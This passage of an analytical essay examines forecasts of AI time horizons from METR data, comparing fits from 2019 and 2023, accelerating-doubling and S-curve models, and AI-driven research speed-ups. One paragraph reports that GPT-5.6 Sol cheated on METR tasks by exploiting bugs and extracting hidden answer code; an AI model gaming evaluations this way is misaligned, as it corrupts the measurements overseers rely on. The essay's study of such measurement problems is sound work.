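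The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is approximate because o3's 121 minutes predates METR's correction of March 2026. If the correction lowered o3's horizon by the full 20%, the three predictions would be 4.6, 7.7 and 16.2 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would still be between the last two. If the predictions start from Claude Opus 4.5 instead, they are all between 7 and 9.5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is above all three, but the two models came out less than three months apart.

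The other two measurements are weaker. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is 17.4 hours, but METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called its expanded task set nearly saturated. Cheating also makes new models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or broke a task's rules, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer.

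The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from a new version of METR's chart, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for a horizon of about a work week (taken here as 40 hours) and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The new chart includes much longer tasks than the old one, so its horizons may not be comparable with o3's horizon.

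Faisal also writes that METR's original chart showed a doubling roughly every four months, as does Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The original figure was about seven months. Four months is close to the doubling time for recent models, so the trend these articles describe in effect leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Leaving out the early models doesn't guarantee a better forecast, though. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) fitted a line only to frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. A line fitted to the longer series, from GPT-2 through o1, the leading model of December 2024, would also have fallen short. It doubles every 208 days and predicts a horizon of about 127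 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with the 320 minutes METR measured. Neither fit contained enough evidence of the speed-up that was under way.

### Which years the forecasters chose

METR's own forecast uses every frontier model since GPT-2, because the slope estimated from two years of data was too uncertain. In METR's January note, Kwa still considers the paper's most important results to be the long-run slope, a doubling of the horizon every six to seven months, and the date when that trend reaches a one-month horizon, which he gives as 2030.

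The same slope reaches that horizon in July 2028 if it starts from Claude Opus 4.5. Models since early 2025 have improved faster than the long-run rate, so starting from the newest one gives an earlier date with the same slope. A forecaster can therefore keep GPT-2 in the fit and still get a fairly early date.

To estimate when organisations might build software with AI instead of buying it, Malo and colleagues fit one trend since 2019 and another since 2023. They extend the fitted lines themselves rather than starting from the latest model. The fit since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days and reaches a working month in September 2027, with a range of April 2027 to February 2028. The fit since 2019 reaches it in November 2028. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the dates become September 2028 for the 2023 fit and August 2030 for the 2019 fit. The ranges come from resampling the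 models, so they leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks. Malo and colleagues call the dates extrapolations and don't offer them as forecasts of when customers will stop buying software.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses only the rate since 2023. The paper asks whether AI that helps with AI research could make progress speed up by itself, with no extra computing power or human researchers. In Tadepalli's model this takes two kinds of improvement. AI must become able to do more of the research tasks, and it must do them with less computation. The time horizon enters the first condition:

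capability returns = k × s × g / ((1 − σ) × R)

Here g is the growth rate of the horizon, R is the growth rate of research staff, and s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more computing power. Tadepalli puts s at 0.46. The number k describes how quickly long tasks become rarer, and σ describes how easily one research task can substitute for another. Progress can sustain itself only if the result is above 1.

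A doubling time of 131 days gives a g of 1.93 a year and capability returns of 3.45. Tadepalli explains the choice of this rate by saying that it better captures the period in which people have applied frontier AI to research. A second reason follows from the formula. Tadepalli's figure for R describes the growth of AI companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so using a horizon trend from 2019 would mean dividing growth in one period by growth in another.

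The choice of growth rate matters little for Tadepalli's conclusion. With everything else unchanged, the capability returns would be about 2.3 using the rate since 2019 and about 5.1 using the rate since 2024, both well above 1. The other condition is much closer to 1, at 1.07. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the horizon's growth rate exactly would remove almost none of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning how fast AI becomes cheaper to run would remove 45% of it. The simulations draw the horizon's growth rate from a range around the post-2023 value that excludes the slower rate since 2019, but the calculation with that rate suggests that including it wouldn't change much.

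### Is growth faster than exponential?

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which would bend the line on METR's chart upwards. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes such a curve. According to the writer Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the curve showed AI completing tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027.

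One reason to expect such a curve is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, since there would be no task length at which it starts to fail. Exponential growth never reaches infinity. In METR's January note, Kwa calls this a good argument that growth will *eventually* become faster than exponential, but the argument doesn't establish when.

The early models can test how strongly the curve has bent so far. Suppose the last doubling before o3 took 120 days, and each doubling was shorter than the previous one by a fraction q. Going back n doublings from o3 then takes

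120 × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1) days, where r = 1 / (1 − q)

If q is zero, this becomes 120 × n. The table shows the horizons that older models should have had.

| Each doubling shorter by | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 minutes | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 10% | 3.6 minutes | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 20% | 6.3 minutes | 59 seconds | 33 seconds |
| METR's estimate | 3.5 minutes | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |

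The three curves' predictions for GPT-4 differ by a factor of about four, and reasonable task sets can change its horizon by a factor of two, so GPT-4 hardly helps to choose between the curves. The predictions for GPT-2 differ by a factor of 2,000. Even if METR's estimate for GPT-2 were wrong by a factor of ten, it would rule out both a constant 120-day doubling since 2019 and doublings that shrink by 20%. Ruling out curves is the best use of the early points in a forecast, and it works even with very imprecise scores.

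A trend in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last fits the old models well, but so would two straight lines, a slow one up to about 2023 and a fast one after it. If the doubling time keeps shrinking by 10%, the horizon becomes infinite about 1,080 days after o3, in spring 2028. If it instead stays constant at 120 days, as on a straight line, the horizon would be about half a working year by then.

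So far, the later models fit the straight line better. The measured values are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A constant doubling time predicts 11 and 37 hours, while a shrinking one predicts 16 and 128. But the shrinking version's figure of 120 days for the last doubling before o3 was chosen in hindsight. With 140 days, it predicts 12 and 59 hours, and GPT-2's implied horizon rises to about 8 seconds, so the trend may still bend gently upward.

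On its tracker page, METR says that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. In the simplest hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Rejecting that curve is only weak evidence against a much milder acceleration, such as one in which each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last.

A bend in the trend line changes long forecasts more than short ones. Suppose the next doubling takes 120 days. Five doublings then take 1.3 years if each is 10% shorter than the last, 1.6 years if all are equal, and 2 years if each is 10% longer. Twelve doublings, which would raise Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to about eleven working years, take 2.4, 3.9 and 7 years in the same three cases.

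The AI Futures Project's later forecasting model has a parameter for this, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". Kwa points out that changing it can move the date of the first "Automated Coder", the model's milestone for automating coding, from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it. GPT-2's score can limit estimates of how much the trend has bent so far, but the parameter concerns future doublings. METR has also published a simpler, eight-parameter model by Kwa, based on the AI Futures one.

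Forecasters have also tested the curve in *AI 2027* against new models. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter, β-redex, replied that the scenario's curve showed 4 hours by the end of that year and that no model was likely to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then.

The longest 80% horizon in Malo and colleagues' data, for a model from April 2026, is 3.1 hours. So β-redex was right that the curve ran ahead of the models. But 3.1 hours is more than seven times 25 minutes, after only eight months, so the longer horizon arrived soon after the deadline. (METR measured the two models on different versions of its task set.)

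Naam thinks the gap is much larger for real work. Google's AI models succeed 80% of the time on its own research tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The curve in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times higher. He also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend. These results are a serious problem for forecasts that turn horizons into research output, but they don't help decide which old models belong in the fit, because nobody has run GPT-2 or GPT-4 on those tasks.

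Other recent evidence supports a speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thinks the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If better AI speeds up the development of the next AI, doubling times should keep getting shorter. But Anthropic had METR redact most of the reasoning behind the 80%, and Anthropic's test scores show one sudden change of pace, around October 2025, which looks more like a single shift to a faster steady trend than continuous acceleration.

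### The S-curve reading

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fits a levelling-off about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve directly to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h = γ × σ(a × d + b)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula, and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and flattens from there. Ge and colleagues placed the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

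The comparison is less damaging to METR than it looks, because the two fits measure error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a doubling counts the same at 2 seconds as at 2 hours. Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself, in minutes. Predicting one minute for GPT-2, 30 times METR's figure, adds less than 1 to their sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300. The early models therefore have almost no influence on their curve, even though they are in the data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing fits with different measures of error isn't fair.

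New models soon overtook this curve. On METR's old tests, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 138 minutes in August. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so a curve with an inflection point between those scores in June has a ceiling of a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 scored above that ceiling, at 289 minutes on the same tests, and METR had added it to the tracker in December 2025, two months before Ge and colleagues' paper. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached three times the ceiling. According to METR's tracker page, such fits are unreliable in general because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

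In their second and more interesting proposal, Ge and colleagues treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training to reason, each following its own S-curve. In their fit, the inflection points fall in November 2024 for the first and June 2026 for the second. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later. Extending METR's long-run rate from o3 gives a horizon of about 9 hours in June 2026. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so the plateau should be below 20 hours. If Astra's reported horizon of a work week is roughly right, growth hasn't levelled off on schedule.

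One model's results on a new set of tasks aren't a decisive test, and Ge and colleagues themselves say that continued exponential growth is plausible. They also allow that breakthroughs could start further S-curves, which makes their general idea hard to refute, because any continued growth could be attributed to a breakthrough.

The early data does speak against the simplest version of that idea. Ge and colleagues prove that a series of equal, evenly spaced S-curves multiplied together gives growth that is exponential at first and then slows gradually as each technology matures. METR's series since 2019 has sped up instead. (Their fitted model can speed up for a while, because reasoning enters only with the first reasoning models.)

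Their paper also explains that a forecaster who extends the line from GPT-2 assumes new methods will keep arriving about as often, and helping about as much, as they did over the years the line covers. In those years, developers at first mainly made models larger, then introduced instruction training, and then reasoning.

### Keeping or dropping the old models

A longer series makes the estimated slope more stable. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, the trend would start at GPT-4, whose estimated time horizon fell by about a third when METR rebuilt its tests.

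The case for dropping the old models is that their scores come from one-step questions rather than long tasks, and that developers now train models differently. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could increase this kind of training very quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budget. If that explanation is right, the rate of progress in GPT-2's time is weak evidence for the rate in 2026.

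The same post's forecast still depends on the old rate. It predicted that the fast growth would end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast, and assumed that the doubling time would then return to seven months. By then, two years at the fast rate would have put models about ten times ahead of the old trend. A commenter argued that the 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier slope after o3. METR's November chart shows no such slowdown, if the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is right, but the post's deadline for the slowdown hasn't passed.

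For forecasts of the next year or two, the rate since 2023 is the more sensible choice. It gave the closest estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, while estimates based on the rate since 2019 have been too low for every later model in the comparison. For dates further ahead, a forecaster has to judge how long current training methods will keep producing gains at the recent rate. If they stop doing so, the rate since 2019 is a reasonable guess for progress after that.

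The choice of years also matters less as models get closer to the target. From a horizon of 40 hours, one working month is about two doublings away. At the three rates in METR's January table, models would take 13, 9 or 6 months to get there.
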